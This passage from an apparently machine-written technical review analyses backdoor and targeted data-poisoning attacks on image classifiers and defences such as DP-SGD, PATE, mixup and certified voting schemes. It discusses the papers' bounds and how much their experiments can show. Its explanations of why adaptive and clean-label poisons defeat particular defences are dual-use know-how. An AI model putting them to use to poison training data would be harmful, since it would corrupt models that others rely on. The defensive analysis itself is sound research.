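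Borgnia and colleagues tested DP-SGD on ResNet-18 and avoided this problem by clipping the average gradient of the whole batch to a length of 1, then adding noise. This limits the size of the whole step rather than each example's contribution to it. In the earlier batch of 100, one poison has a gradient of length 20. If the 99 clean gradients partly cancel and add a length of 0.3 to the average, the average is at most 0.5 long, so a batch-level limit of 1 has no effect. The poison still contributes 0.20, twenty times what per-example clipping would allow. If the poison's gradient were 1,000 long, the limit would shorten the whole step, but nearly all of what remained would come from the poison.

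Batch-level clipping limits one example's influence only by limiting the whole step. Replacing one image could in principle reverse the step, changing it by up to 2 units. With per-example clipping at the same norm, the change would be at most 0.02. Hiding one image's influence under batch-level clipping therefore takes about 100 times as much noise. Batch normalisation also keeps running averages of the network's internal values for use after training, and the method neither clips those averages nor adds noise to them. With the small amounts of noise that Borgnia and colleagues used, the method provides no useful privacy guarantee.

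A gradient-matching attack still had 86.25% poison success against a version of "DP-SGD" that clipped the batch's average gradient and added a little noise to it. This result shows that the version tested is a weak defence, but it doesn't show how well per-example clipping would have worked.

Geiping and colleagues probably also used the batch-level method when they tested DP-SGD against Witches' Brew. Their network was also a ResNet-18, and Borgnia and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Witches' Brew, used its software for their own gradient-matching tests. It is also unclear whether Souri and colleagues used the batch-level method for Sleeper Agent, since their main experiments used ResNet-18 as well. A developer who wants real DP-SGD on such a network can replace batch normalisation with a component that normalises each image separately, but a fair comparison then needs an undefended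 version of the changed network.

### A dirty-label backdoor that clipping almost eliminated

Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*, did clip each example's gradient, and their results look far better. They used much the same MNIST backdoor as Chen and colleagues, inverting corner pixels and changing the label to the next digit up, and trained a small convolutional network with C = 1. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

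| Training | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.85%, 98.93% | 97.12%, 98.95% | 98.10%, 99.11% |
| Clipping only | 0.23%, 97.66% | 0.35%, 97.84% | 0.30%, 97.46% |
| Clipping and noise (σ = 0.1) | 0.25%, 97.55% | 0.28%, 97.70% | 0.39%, 97.34% |

Attack success stayed below 0.5% in every test with clipping, including those with σ = 0.5 and clipping norms from 0.5 to 3. Noise made no visible difference to attack success. These results are consistent with Jagielski and Oprea's 2021 argument that DP-SGD may owe its robustness to settings other than its noise.

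However, two features of this attack made it easier to defend against. A poisoned "3" labelled "4" conflicts with thousands of clean threes, so its gradient is large and clipping removes most of its extra influence. The backdoor also had no single target class, so the network had to learn a different answer for each of the ten digits, which is harder than learning to label every image with a patch "dog". A clean-label poison has the same label as the clean images of its class, so training on those images should not push the network in the opposite direction.

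Du and colleagues mainly wanted to detect poison. A network trained with clipping does not fit the rare, mislabelled digits, so their loss stays high and the defender can pick them out. They scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 when every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. With 5% poison, the score rose from 14.85 for ordinary training to 95.33 with clipping alone. Correctly labelled poison would be harder to find this way, because its loss may be low even if the network ignores the trigger.

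### Which settings matter, and two alternatives

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, compared DP-SGD with other private training methods on CIFAR-10. They froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only two new layers on top. These layers contain no batch normalisation, so per-example clipping works. For the attack, they added a patch to half of the images in one class and relabelled them as another, creating 2,500 dirty-label poisons. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time and clean accuracy was 91.24%.

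More noise lowered both attack success and clean accuracy, but the size of both drops depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Tightening the clipping norm did not steadily reduce attack success, and with SGD the pattern changed when Razmi and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01. They suspect that a low learning rate, heavy noise and a tight clipping norm together prevent the network from learning ordinary images but not the trigger, which is simple and always the same. A defender could then lose accuracy without removing the backdoor. Razmi and colleagues conclude that differences in these settings help explain why published results for DP-SGD disagree.

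Attack success also rose with the share of poisoned images. With epsilon fixed at 1, DP-SGD stopped the attack completely when at most 10% of the source class (500 images) was poisoned, but it reduced accuracy by about 10%.

They also tested PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). The developer splits the private data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" network on each. The teachers then vote on labels for a further set of images, and a "student" network learns from these images and the winning labels. To protect privacy, the developer adds noise to the votes and limits how many images the teachers label. The experiment used 200 teachers, each trained on about 200 images.

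The most useful setting in PATE was the voting threshold, the number of teachers that had to agree on an image's label before the student trained on it. It was 180 in the final comparison. Teachers that had seen only a few poisons disagreed about images with the trigger, so the threshold removed most of those images. PATE without noise, and therefore without a privacy guarantee, gave the study's best combination of accuracy and protection. Adding enough noise to the votes to stop the backdoor lowered accuracy sharply.

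PATE would probably do worse against clean-label poison. A picture of a dog with a patch still looks like a dog, so the teachers should agree on its label, and the student would train on the picture with that label. If many of the student's dog pictures had the patch, the student could learn the backdoor from correct labels, as an ordinary network does.

Label differential privacy (Label-DP) hides only the training labels. Razmi and colleagues tested two versions, both of which weaken the association between a trigger and a false label. In LP-2ST, the developer trains a first model on part of the data, with some labels randomly replaced, and uses its predictions to choose more plausible replacements in the second stage. In ALIBI, the developer adds random noise to every label and then estimates the true label from the noisy one during training.

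For each method, Razmi and colleagues looked for the weakest privacy setting that kept attack success at or below 1% when 10% of the source class was poisoned.

| Method | What it protects | Epsilon | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Whole examples | 2 | 88.67% | 140 seconds |
| PATE | Whole examples | Infinite (no noise) | 85.02% | 220 seconds |
| ALIBI | Labels only | 2 | 89.53% | 59 seconds |
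| LP-2ST | Labels only | 0.9 | 79.9% | 58 seconds |

ALIBI was slightly more accurate than DP-SGD and took less than half the time, but its success should not carry over to clean-label attacks. Label-DP limits the effect of changing a label, and a clean-label attacker changes only images. If ALIBI estimates the true label of a poisoned dog image, it gets "dog", which is what the attacker wants the network to learn. The epsilons in the table are also not comparable between the two kinds of method, since they measure protection for different things.

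### Why clipping and noise cost accuracy

Poisoned images produce long gradients, but so do clean images that are hard to classify, such as those of an unusual dog breed. Clipping reduces the influence of both. The network then learns common patterns well but rare ones badly, and Du and colleagues cite evidence that private training reduces accuracy most for small classes and subgroups.

Noise does more damage in larger networks because every parameter receives its own share. For a network with d parameters, the noise in the average gradient has a total length of about

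σ × C × √d ÷ B

With a million parameters, a batch of 100, and σ and C both equal to 1, the noise added to the average gradient has a length of about 10, but clipping limits the average gradient itself to a length of at most 1. Training still makes progress because the noise points in a new random direction at every step, while the gradients of clean examples keep pointing in roughly the same direction. Larger batches reduce the noise in each step, but they use each example more often, which weakens the privacy guarantee unless the developer trains for fewer steps or adds more noise.

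The noise also stays the same size throughout training, while the gradients shrink as the network learns. Hong and colleagues propose scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass through the data. They concede that this gives up the privacy guarantee, but a defender who only wants protection from poisoning may not need it.

A small clipping norm C discards much of the information in the gradients, while a large one requires more noise for the same guarantee. The right value depends on the data and the network, and finding it means training many models. Each run is also slow, because the developer has to compute a separate gradient for every example. In Du and colleagues' experiments, a pass through the data took up to 80 times as long as in ordinary training.

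Using features learned from other data can greatly reduce the loss of accuracy. Razmi and colleagues' DP-SGD model reached 88.67% on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 0.00001, only 2.6 points below the undefended model. Its image features came from ImageNet, so DP-SGD trained only about half a million parameters instead of the whole network's roughly 24 million. By the formula above, that reduces the total length of the noise by about 85%. When Geiping and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, accuracy fell by more than 20 points before the success rate of their gradient-matching attack dropped below 15%. They expected private training on ImageNet to be harder still.

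Pretraining creates security risks. The privacy guarantee covers only the data used in the private stage, so it does not protect against poisoning of the outside data or the pretrained network. Fine-tuning a public network also makes feature-collision attacks, such as the hidden-trigger attack, easier.

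## What a differential privacy guarantee proves about poisoning

Experiments with clipping and noise show only how well they work against the attacks tested, whereas differential privacy provides a mathematical limit that holds for every attack. But the limit is useful only against a handful of poisoned examples, unless the developer adds so much noise that the model usually performs poorly.

### The definition

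Training with random noise can produce many different models from the same data. Differential privacy compares the probabilities of those models for two datasets that differ in one example. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Suppose S contains every model that classifies most birds with a certain patch as dogs, and training on clean data produces such a model 1% of the time. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding one poisoned example can raise this to at most 2.7%. A second raises the limit to 7.4%, and with five the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. The defender doesn't need to know the patch, because the inequality holds for every set S. A positive δ weakens the guarantee by adding a small probability to the limit.

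An example here means an image together with its label, so altering the image counts as a change even if the label stays correct. The guarantee therefore covers clean-label and dirty-label poison equally. Alterations of any size count the same, whether an image is altered by 1/255 or replaced by a different picture, so the guarantee is pessimistic about attackers who can make only faint changes.

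### A lower limit on the attacker's cost

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a bound on poisoning from the definition of differential privacy. The attacker knows the training data, the training procedure and the noise distribution, but not the random values the noise will take, and can change, add or delete up to m examples.

The bound uses a cost C, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, C could be the share of triggered source-class images that the model does not assign to the target class. J(D) is the average of C over the random noise in training on dataset D.

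For δ = 0 and a cost that is never negative, the proof takes three steps. First, the average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve of its probability of exceeding each value a:

J(D) = ∫ P(cost of M(D) > a) da, for a from 0 to infinity

Second, the models with a cost above a form a set S, so the definition applies to them. If D′ differs from D in one example, each probability for D is at most e^ε times the probability for D′. Adding these up over all a gives J(D) ≤ e^ε × J(D′). Third, an attacker who changes m examples can do so one at a time, and each change costs the defender another factor of e^ε. The result is

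J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−mε) × J(clean data)

| Poisons (m) | Share of the clean cost guaranteed at ε = 1 | At ε = 0.1 | ε needed to guarantee half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 90% | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 14% | 0.035 |
| 500 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.0014 |

Twenty poisons were enough for Yang and colleagues' checkerboard attack, and 500 is the standard 1% budget on CIFAR-10. Good accuracy would be very hard to achieve with an ε of 0.0014, because the guarantee limits the influence of any 500 examples, poisoned or not. If 500 genuine photographs showed a rare kind of bird, removing them all could change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of two, so the model could learn little that depends on them.

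Ma and colleagues also prove a version for negative costs, which directly limits the average attack success rate to at most e^(mε) times its value on clean data. An unpoisoned model assigned 5.2% of images with the checkerboard pattern to the target class. If a private model with ε = 1 had the same baseline, one poison could raise the average attack success rate to at most 14%, and two could raise it to at most 38%. For three, this limit is above 100%, and the first version gives a slightly tighter limit of 95% because the attack must miss at least 4.7% of the images.

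DP-SGD uses normally distributed noise, so its δ is always above zero and the bound is weaker. If the cost lies between 0 and 1, it becomes

J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−mε) × (J(clean data) + c) − c, where c = δ ÷ (e^ε − 1)

With δ = 0, the attacker can never reduce the average cost to zero. With a positive δ, the lower bound on that cost reaches zero after a finite number of poisons. Razmi and colleagues trained a DP-SGD model with an ε of 2 and a δ of 0.00001, for which the bound gives no guarantee against seven or more poisons, but attack success stayed at or below 1% with 500.

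### Why a defence can work where the bound guarantees nothing

An attack can still fail when the bound is zero. A network trained without noise has an infinite ε, so the bound does not rule out a single poison taking complete control of it. But 50 Sleeper Agent poisons made an undefended ResNet-18 misclassify only about a quarter of triggered images as the target class.

The bound is pessimistic because it must hold for every pair of datasets and every private training procedure with the same ε. It assumes each poison can have as much influence as the definition permits, and the influence of all m poisons adds up perfectly. A clean-label attacker is unlikely to achieve this with correctly labelled photographs and changes of 16/255, especially without knowing the network's starting weights. The bound also doesn't account for how the network learns. Clipping alone almost eliminated Du and colleagues'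 dirty-label backdoor, even with an infinite ε, for which the bound guarantees nothing.

Ma and colleagues tested how close a real attack could get to the bound. They attacked two simple models, logistic regression and ridge regression. Training added noise to either the objective or the finished model, instead of to the gradients. The attack used gradient descent to alter selected examples and so reduce the attacker's average loss over many draws of the noise.

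One experiment used the medical records of 310 orthopaedic patients, with ε = 0.1. The attacker wanted the model to classify ten similar patients with abnormal spines as normal. Altering the measurements of up to 100 patients, but not their labels, brought the average loss, measured against the attacker's desired answer, below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both answers even odds. The attack succeeded with both kinds of noise. In another experiment, with ε = 1, the attacker wanted the model to overrate a poor wine and could change the training wines' ratings as well as their measurements. Altering 100 of the 1,598 wines substantially reduced the loss measured against the attacker's desired rating.

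Attacks were less effective when they could move fewer points. On an artificial dataset of 317 points, an attack meant to push the model towards chosen parameters reached a cost of 3.43 by moving 10 points and 1.20 by moving all of them, where a lower cost means a more successful attack.

None of the attacks reached the bound. Ma and colleagues suggest that analysing the particular training procedure might give a tighter bound, or that a better attack might come closer to the existing one. With 100 poisons, attack costs moved towards the bound as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5. This is weak evidence that the bound is accurate, because for non-negative costs the bound was already below 0.005% of the clean cost at ε = 0.1, so the attacks moved towards it simply by getting closer to complete success.

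### The DP-InstaHide theorem

Borgnia and colleagues use the same bound to explain why mixup protects against poison. Their method, DP-InstaHide, averages k images with equal weights and adds random noise to every pixel of the blend. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which produces large values more often than a normal distribution does, and σ is its scale. If the developer makes T blends from n images, the theorem gives a guarantee with δ = 0 and

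ε = T × ln(1 − k/n + (k/n) × e^(1/(kσ))) ≤ T ÷ (kσ)

A given image appears in a blend with probability k/n. The theorem assumes that any two images are at most 1 apart in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their pixel values. Replacing one image in a blend of k then moves the average by at most 1/k. With Laplace noise of scale σ added, this shift changes the probability density of any given output by at most a factor of e^(1/(kσ)). The guarantee weakens with every blend the developer makes.

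Borgnia and colleagues conclude that k-way mixup makes the guarantee at least k times stronger, and Borgnia and colleagues repeated the claim in a 2022 workshop version. The simplified formula on the right supports this, since its value is inversely proportional to k. The exact formula on the left gives a different picture. For n = T = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10, it gives these values:

| Noise scale σ | Exact ε, no mixup | Exact ε, four-way mixup | Reduction in exact ε | Simplified ε, four-way mixup |
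|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 1.04 times | 1,250 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.14 | 1.5 times | 12,500 |
| 0.1 | 18,250 | 44.7 | 408 times | 125,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.46 million | 778,000 | 5.7 times | 1.25 million |
| 0.001 | 49.5 million | 12.0 million | 4.1 times | 12.5 million |

Four-way mixup reduces ε at least fourfold when there is little noise, as claimed, but ε is still too large for the guarantee to be useful. Mixup hardly helps once there is enough noise for a useful guarantee. The reduction is less than fourfold whenever ε with mixup is below about 4, and with very heavy noise ε approaches T ÷ (nσ) for any mixture width.

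Mixup also does not beat the simplest alternative, which is to add noise to each image once and train on the results. Borgnia and colleagues give the ε of this method as 1/σ. When T = n, their exact formula for mixup never gives a smaller ε. At σ = 1, for example, it gives 1.14 for four-way mixup, compared with 1 for noise alone. A better proof might still show an advantage for mixup.

### What epsilon follows from the noise in the tests

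Borgnia and colleagues' experiments added noise to each pixel value at scales from 2/255 to 32/255. The theorem requires the set of images to have an L1 diameter of 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so two images can be up to 3,072 apart. Dividing both the pixel values and the noise by 3,072 meets this requirement, but reduces a noise scale of 16/255, or about 0.063, to 0.00002. With four-way mixup and T = 50,000, the exact formula then gives an ε of about 610 million. At 32/255, the largest scale tested, ε is still about 306 million.

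Without the rescaling, the formula gives an ε of about 211 at 16/255, but the images do not meet the theorem's condition. Neither value protects against even one poison. At ε = 211, the bound guarantees only e^(−211) of the clean cost, which is effectively zero.

Borgnia and colleagues plot ε against mixture width for each noise level and write that the theory predicts the measured protection "surprisingly well". It can predict only relative protection. More noise and wider blends lower ε with or without the rescaling, and both also tend to weaken an attack. The matching trends are evidence that blending and noise help, but the guarantee itself cannot explain the protection.

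The guarantee is still too weak to be useful when the attacker is restricted to clean-label changes. A perturbation of 16/255 on every value moves an image by at most 193 in L1 distance, instead of 3,072. With noise of the same scale and four-way mixup, the simplified formula still gives an ε of about 38 million. These figures assume that the developer makes only 50,000 blends. If training makes new blends on each of 40 passes through the data, T and ε are 40 times larger. The theorem covers only the blended images and not their labels, though this matters less against an attacker who leaves the labels unchanged.

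Adding enough noise to make ε small would damage training. Li, Cao and Yao report in *NeuroMixGDP* that mixup on raw images performs drastically worse with the noise that differential privacy requires.

When mixup is combined with DP-SGD, one image can appear in several blends, so clipping the gradient of each blend doesn't limit the image's total influence. Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues show that treating pairs of examples as single units lowers test accuracy to about 50%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary DP-SGD. They instead blend altered copies of a single image, so that each gradient still depends on one example. This preserves the privacy guarantee, but clean images no longer dilute a poisoned image, because it is blended only with copies of itself.

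### Guarantees for individual predictions

Ma and colleagues' bound is on an average over models, so it gives little information about any single prediction. A certificate guarantees that the prediction for one test image stays the same under every attack within a stated budget. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives such certificates from DP-SGD.

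The defender trains many models on the same data, each with new random noise, and lets them vote on the test image. Suppose 99% vote "bird", and each change to the training data can multiply the share of other votes by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, 39 changes can raise that share from 1% to at most 49.4%, so "bird" still wins. With ε = 1, the same argument covers only three changes.

The 2026 method improves on this by using more than one pair of ε and δ. The same training procedure satisfies many pairs, because accepting a larger ε allows a smaller δ. The smallest δ for each ε forms a curve called the privacy profile, which the paper calls the dual view of privacy. The primal view describes how reliably an observer could tell from the model which of two datasets the developer used. Both views contain the same information, but privacy profiles make it practical to calculate the combined effect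 of thousands of DP-SGD steps and a different kind of noise added to the test image.

If p₁ is the winning class's share of the vote and p₂ is the runner-up's, the prediction is safe when

max over ε of e^(−ε) × (p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) × (1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

where δ(ε) is the privacy profile for the attacker's whole budget. The first term is a lower limit on the winner's share after an attack. The second is a lower limit on the share that does not go to the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead.

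The paper considers one attacker who can add or remove up to R training examples, and another who can perturb up to R training images within an L2 bound (a limit on the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Both can also perturb the test image within an L2 bound. The second attacker is closer to the usual clean-label attacker, but the experiments with it use only MNIST digits, with extra noise on the training images.

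For additions and removals, the experiments also include CIFAR-10. They use a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with its batch normalisation layers frozen so that per-example clipping works. The batch size is 128, the noise multiplier is 3 and the clipping norm is 1. The paper notes that the subsampled noise at these settings behaves much like ordinary normal noise. That approximation gives the following budgets for eight passes through CIFAR-10, if all the other votes go to one rival class and the attacker leaves the test image unchanged:

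| Share of models that agree | Additions and removals covered | Altered training images covered |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14 | 7 |
| 90% | 26 | 13 |
| 99% | 48 | 24 |
| 99.9% | 64 | 32 |

An altered image counts as one removal and one addition, so the values in the last column are half those in the middle one. Even with 99% agreement, the certificate covers only about 0.05% of the training set. With the other settings unchanged, the defender would need about 20 times as much noise to cover Sleeper Agent's 500 poisons. Longer training also weakens the guarantee, which after 15 passes covers 35 additions and removals instead of 48.

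The paper measures usefulness by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a guaranteed prediction. Certified accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, because images with less agreement among the models lose their certificates first. A 2023 DP-SGD certificate overstated its protection because it did not account for R examples moving a gradient up to R times as far as one. The 2026 paper corrects this before comparing the two.

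A certificate that covers only changes to the training data can help against a backdoor. If the defender computes it for an image that contains the trigger, it guarantees that removing the poison would not change the prediction. But models trained without the poison might still misclassify the image because of the trigger itself. The joint certificate also covers that effect if the trigger is small enough. In the MNIST experiments with perturbed training images, the trigger can change the test image by at most 0.2 in L2 distance. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that allows one pixel to change by a fifth of its range, or every pixel by less than 2/255, so an ordinary visible patch far exceeds the limit.

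The certificates also require a lot of computing. To be 99.9% confident that at least 99% of all possible models would agree, a defender has to train almost 700 models and find no disagreement among them. The defender can train these in parallel and in advance.

### Certificates from smoothing and from partitioning

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the data instead of the gradients. The defender trains many models on noisy copies of the training set and takes a vote. The code for *Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* implements it for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, two-class subsets of ImageNet and spam. According to the 2026 paper, the method's definition of backdoor robustness does not cover joint changes to the training data and the test input.

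The smoothing certificate holds up to a limit on the total size of the attacker's changes, however many images they alter. In its basic form, with 99% agreement and normal noise of standard deviation 1 on every pixel value, it covers a total L2 distance of 2.3 over the whole training set. Changing every pixel value in one CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 already gives a distance of 3.5. Smoothing can therefore cover many tiny perturbations but not one poison of that strength, whereas the DP-SGD certificate for additions and removals covers a few poisons of any strength.

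Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training set into separate parts by a fixed rule and trains one model on each. Adding or removing an example affects only one model, so it changes at most one vote. If 80 out of 100 models vote "bird" and 15 vote "dog", the attacker needs at least 33 changes to put "dog" ahead. A unanimous vote can withstand 49 changes, about the same as the DP-SGD certificate with 99% agreement. The method doesn't need clipping or noise on the gradients, and the 2026 paper shows how to combine it with noise on the test image.

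The disadvantage is that each of the 100 models trains on only 500 CIFAR-10 images. Using more parts would tolerate more poisoned images but leave each model with even less data. If an attacker alters 500 images spread evenly over the 100 parts, every model trains on about five of them, and even a unanimous vote has no guarantee.

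## Tests on gradient-matching poisoning and on attackers who know the defence

A certificate covers every attack within its budget, including attacks by someone who knows the defence. If a defence has no useful certificate, only testing can show how well it works against such an attacker. The most direct tests use Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack by Geiping and colleagues, which is targeted poisoning without a trigger rather than a backdoor attack.

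### What Witches' Brew can show about backdoors

A trial of Witches' Brew succeeds only if the trained network gives the chosen test image the attacker's label. The standard test uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and a perturbation bound of 16/255. Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of image and label, and trained eight networks on each poisoned dataset. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials, while clean accuracy stayed at about 92%. On ImageNet, it succeeded in 80% of trials with 0.05% of the training set poisoned and a bound of 8/255.

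Sleeper Agent also works by matching gradients, so a change to training that disrupts Witches' Brew might weaken Sleeper Agent too. But tests against Witches' Brew give little evidence about whether a network will learn a trigger. For example, CutMix protected better than mixup against visible patches but worse against Witches' Brew when the attacker had not prepared for either defence.

A backdoor also has to work on a whole class of images. When Geiping and colleagues used 500 poisons to target several images at once, the success rate per image fell from 90% for one image to 65% for two and 36% for four. Sleeper Agent can reach 85% with the same number of poisons, probably because triggered images share a class and a trigger, whereas Geiping's target images had little in common.

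### Defences in the original paper

Geiping and colleagues first tested a filter that removes outliers, on a class in which 2,000 of the 5,000 images were poisoned. When the filter removed 500 images, an average of 248 were poisoned, compared with 200 for random deletion. When it removed 1,000, 467 were poisoned, compared with 400 for random deletion, and more than 1,500 poisoned images remained in the training set. The poisoned images had a feature distribution much like that of the clean ones. Activation clustering is a different defence, but it also relies on poisoned images producing different activations from clean ones.

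They also tested DP-SGD and confirmed in their appendix that they used batch-level clipping. They kept the clipping norm at 1 and varied only the noise, citing Hong and colleagues for the view that noise is the key factor. Hong and colleagues' results for several poisons are consistent with that view, but in their results for a single poison, clipping provided most of the protection.

The defence greatly reduced clean accuracy, and an attacker who knew the noise level could counter it with a simple adjustment.

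### Unaware and adaptive attackers

Borgnia and colleagues (2020) ran the same attack against a wider range of defences. They tested an unaware attacker, who expected ordinary training with random crops and flips, and an adaptive attacker, who knew which defence the victim used.

Cutout, one of the defences tested, blacks out a random part of each training image. MaxUp, another of them, makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the copy that gives the highest loss. In this test, the copies were four cutout versions of the image.

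| Training | Poison success, unaware attacker | Poison success, adaptive attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

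Four-way mixup, MaxUp and DP-SGD with the higher noise level stopped nearly all attacks when the attacker didn't know the defence. When the attacker knew the defence and adapted to it, only MaxUp kept the poison success rate well below half. More than half of these adaptive attacks succeeded against four-way mixup.

Borgnia and colleagues conclude that data augmentation, unlike DP-SGD, barely reduces clean accuracy. That is true of mixup, CutMix and cutout, but none of these kept the adaptive attacker's success rate below 60%. Four-way mixup reduced clean accuracy by 4.6 points and MaxUp by 6. DP-SGD with noise of 0.05 lowered it by 10.5 points, so the augmentations still offered a better trade-off in this test.

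CutMix is the only defence in the table that did better against the adaptive attacker. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that the attacker can plan for mixup, which leaves the whole perturbation in the blended image, but cannot predict where CutMix will cut. This could explain why preparing for CutMix didn't help the attacker, but not why it would make the attack weaker. The difference between 75% and 60% is small enough to be due to chance.

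### How little 20 runs can show

Each figure in the table is an average over 20 runs, each with a random image and a random label. If 9 of the 20 attacks get past a defence (45%), the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. If only one does (5%), the true rate could be as high as 24%.

The drop from 90% to 5% is far too large to be chance, and so is the rise from 5% to 55% when the attacker prepared for four-way mixup. The gap between 72% for mixup and 60% for CutMix amounts to only two or three runs, so the table can't show which is better against an adaptive attacker. Nor can it show whether two-way mixup protects against such an attacker at all, since 72% and 90% differ by fewer than four runs.

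The number of runs must also have varied, because 20 yes-or-no results can only give multiples of 5%, and the table includes 1%, 72%, 77% and 86%. Some of these rates may be averages over several networks trained on the same poisoned data, as in the original Witches' Brew experiments. Repeating a trial with the same image adds less information than testing a new image, because some images are much easier to attack than others.

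Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much attack success varies with the target image and the wrong label. They used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 test images of airplanes with each of the nine wrong labels, and trained eight networks for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the combinations succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. A random sample of 20 can easily contain too many easy or too many hard cases.

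The attack was weakest on images that the network classified correctly throughout clean training. For airplanes, it succeeded 47.28% of the time on the images easiest for the network to classify and 93.83% of the time on the hardest. In a larger set of 9,000 combinations, chosen from the easiest and hardest images in every class, a network trained on clean data already gave the attacker's label in 1,135, so these needed no poison.

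Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for the hardest targets as well as an average. The same applies to defences, because an average doesn't show which images they protect. If four-way mixup lets through 55% of adaptive attacks, it may protect every image about half the time, or only the images that were already hard to poison.

### An uneven comparison in the 2021 paper

The 2021 paper by Borgnia and colleagues compares mixup with other defences against gradient matching. It reports poison success of 86.25% for DP-SGD with noise of 0.01 and 5% for four-way mixup, without stating whether the attacker knew the defence. The DP-SGD figure matches the 2020 result for an adaptive attacker (86%), and the mixup figure matches the result for an unaware one, so mixup's large advantage may partly reflect a difference in what the attackers knew.

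If the figures come from those experiments, the comparison is unfair to DP-SGD. The figures to compare are 77% for DP-SGD and 5% for mixup against an unaware attacker, and 86% and 55% against an adaptive attacker. Mixup does better against both attackers, but by much less against the adaptive one.

The noise level also matters. With noise of 0.05, DP-SGD let through 1% of attacks that didn't account for the defence and 40% of those that did. This protection was at least as good as that of four-way mixup, but clean accuracy was about six points lower.

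In the same comparison, the figure is 30% for activation clustering, 90% for the Deep k-NN filter and 95% for spectral signatures. The result for activation clustering is surprisingly good, given that the outlier filter in the original paper hardly beat random deletion. The paper describes no attack designed for activation clustering, so the attacker probably didn't know about the defence. If so, the fair comparison is with mixup's 5%, not its 55%.

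The 30% is also reported without a clean accuracy. Activation clustering can discard a large part of a class, and losing many images of the attacker's chosen class could weaken the attack even if the filter can't recognise the poison. The result could therefore reflect good detection or heavy deletion. It could also be luck, since 30% is about six successes in 20 runs.

Activation clustering works against some targeted attacks. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested it on Bullseye Polytope, which gathers the poisons around the chosen image in feature space. The victim retrained only the last layer of a known network. Activation clustering reduced poison success from 100% to zero, and clean accuracy fell only from 91.97% to 91.34%. These conditions suit a filter because the poisons form a group. In the same test, 85% of attacks still succeeded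 against DP-SGD at its highest noise level, and clean accuracy fell to 69.78%.

### ImageNet and mixup with added noise

Borgnia and colleagues also tested mixup on ImageNet, with ten trials per setting. Poisoning succeeded in 90% of trials without a defence, 50% with two-way mixup and 30% with four-way mixup. They conclude that the effects seen on CIFAR-10 carry over to other datasets. That is probably right for four-way mixup, but the result for two-way mixup differs from the undefended one by only four trials. They report neither clean accuracy nor the type of attacker for these tests. If the attacker was unaware of the defence, four-way mixup protected less well than on CIFAR-10, where poisoning succeeded in 5% of trials.

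Borgnia and colleagues tested DP-InstaHide, their combination of mixup and Laplace noise, on CIFAR-10 against an adaptive attacker. It tended to protect better when they mixed more images together and added more noise. Adding noise to CutMix or MaxUp also helped, though their theorem does not cover those combinations.

The strongest result came from MaxUp with noise at a scale of 16/255, which cut the adaptive attack's success rate to zero, from 20% with MaxUp alone. Noise at that scale changes each pixel value by 16/255 on average, which is the most the attacker may change any value, so it is not surprising that it masks the perturbation. If this test also used 20 runs, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

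### Why knowing the defence helps the attacker

A gradient-matching attacker has to predict how the victim's network will respond to the poison during training. A defence the attacker does not expect makes this prediction less accurate, which weakens the attack. An attacker who knows the defence can predict the response better, so part of the protection against an unaware attacker is lost once the defence is public.

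Geiping and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that most changes to training, even a different learning rate or optimiser, would weaken an attack that was not prepared for them. In the original Witches' Brew experiments, when the victim used random crops and flips, the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time if the attacker had not allowed for them and 91.25% of the time if the attacker had. Judged by the first figure alone, crops and flips would seem to protect better than mixup did in the table above.

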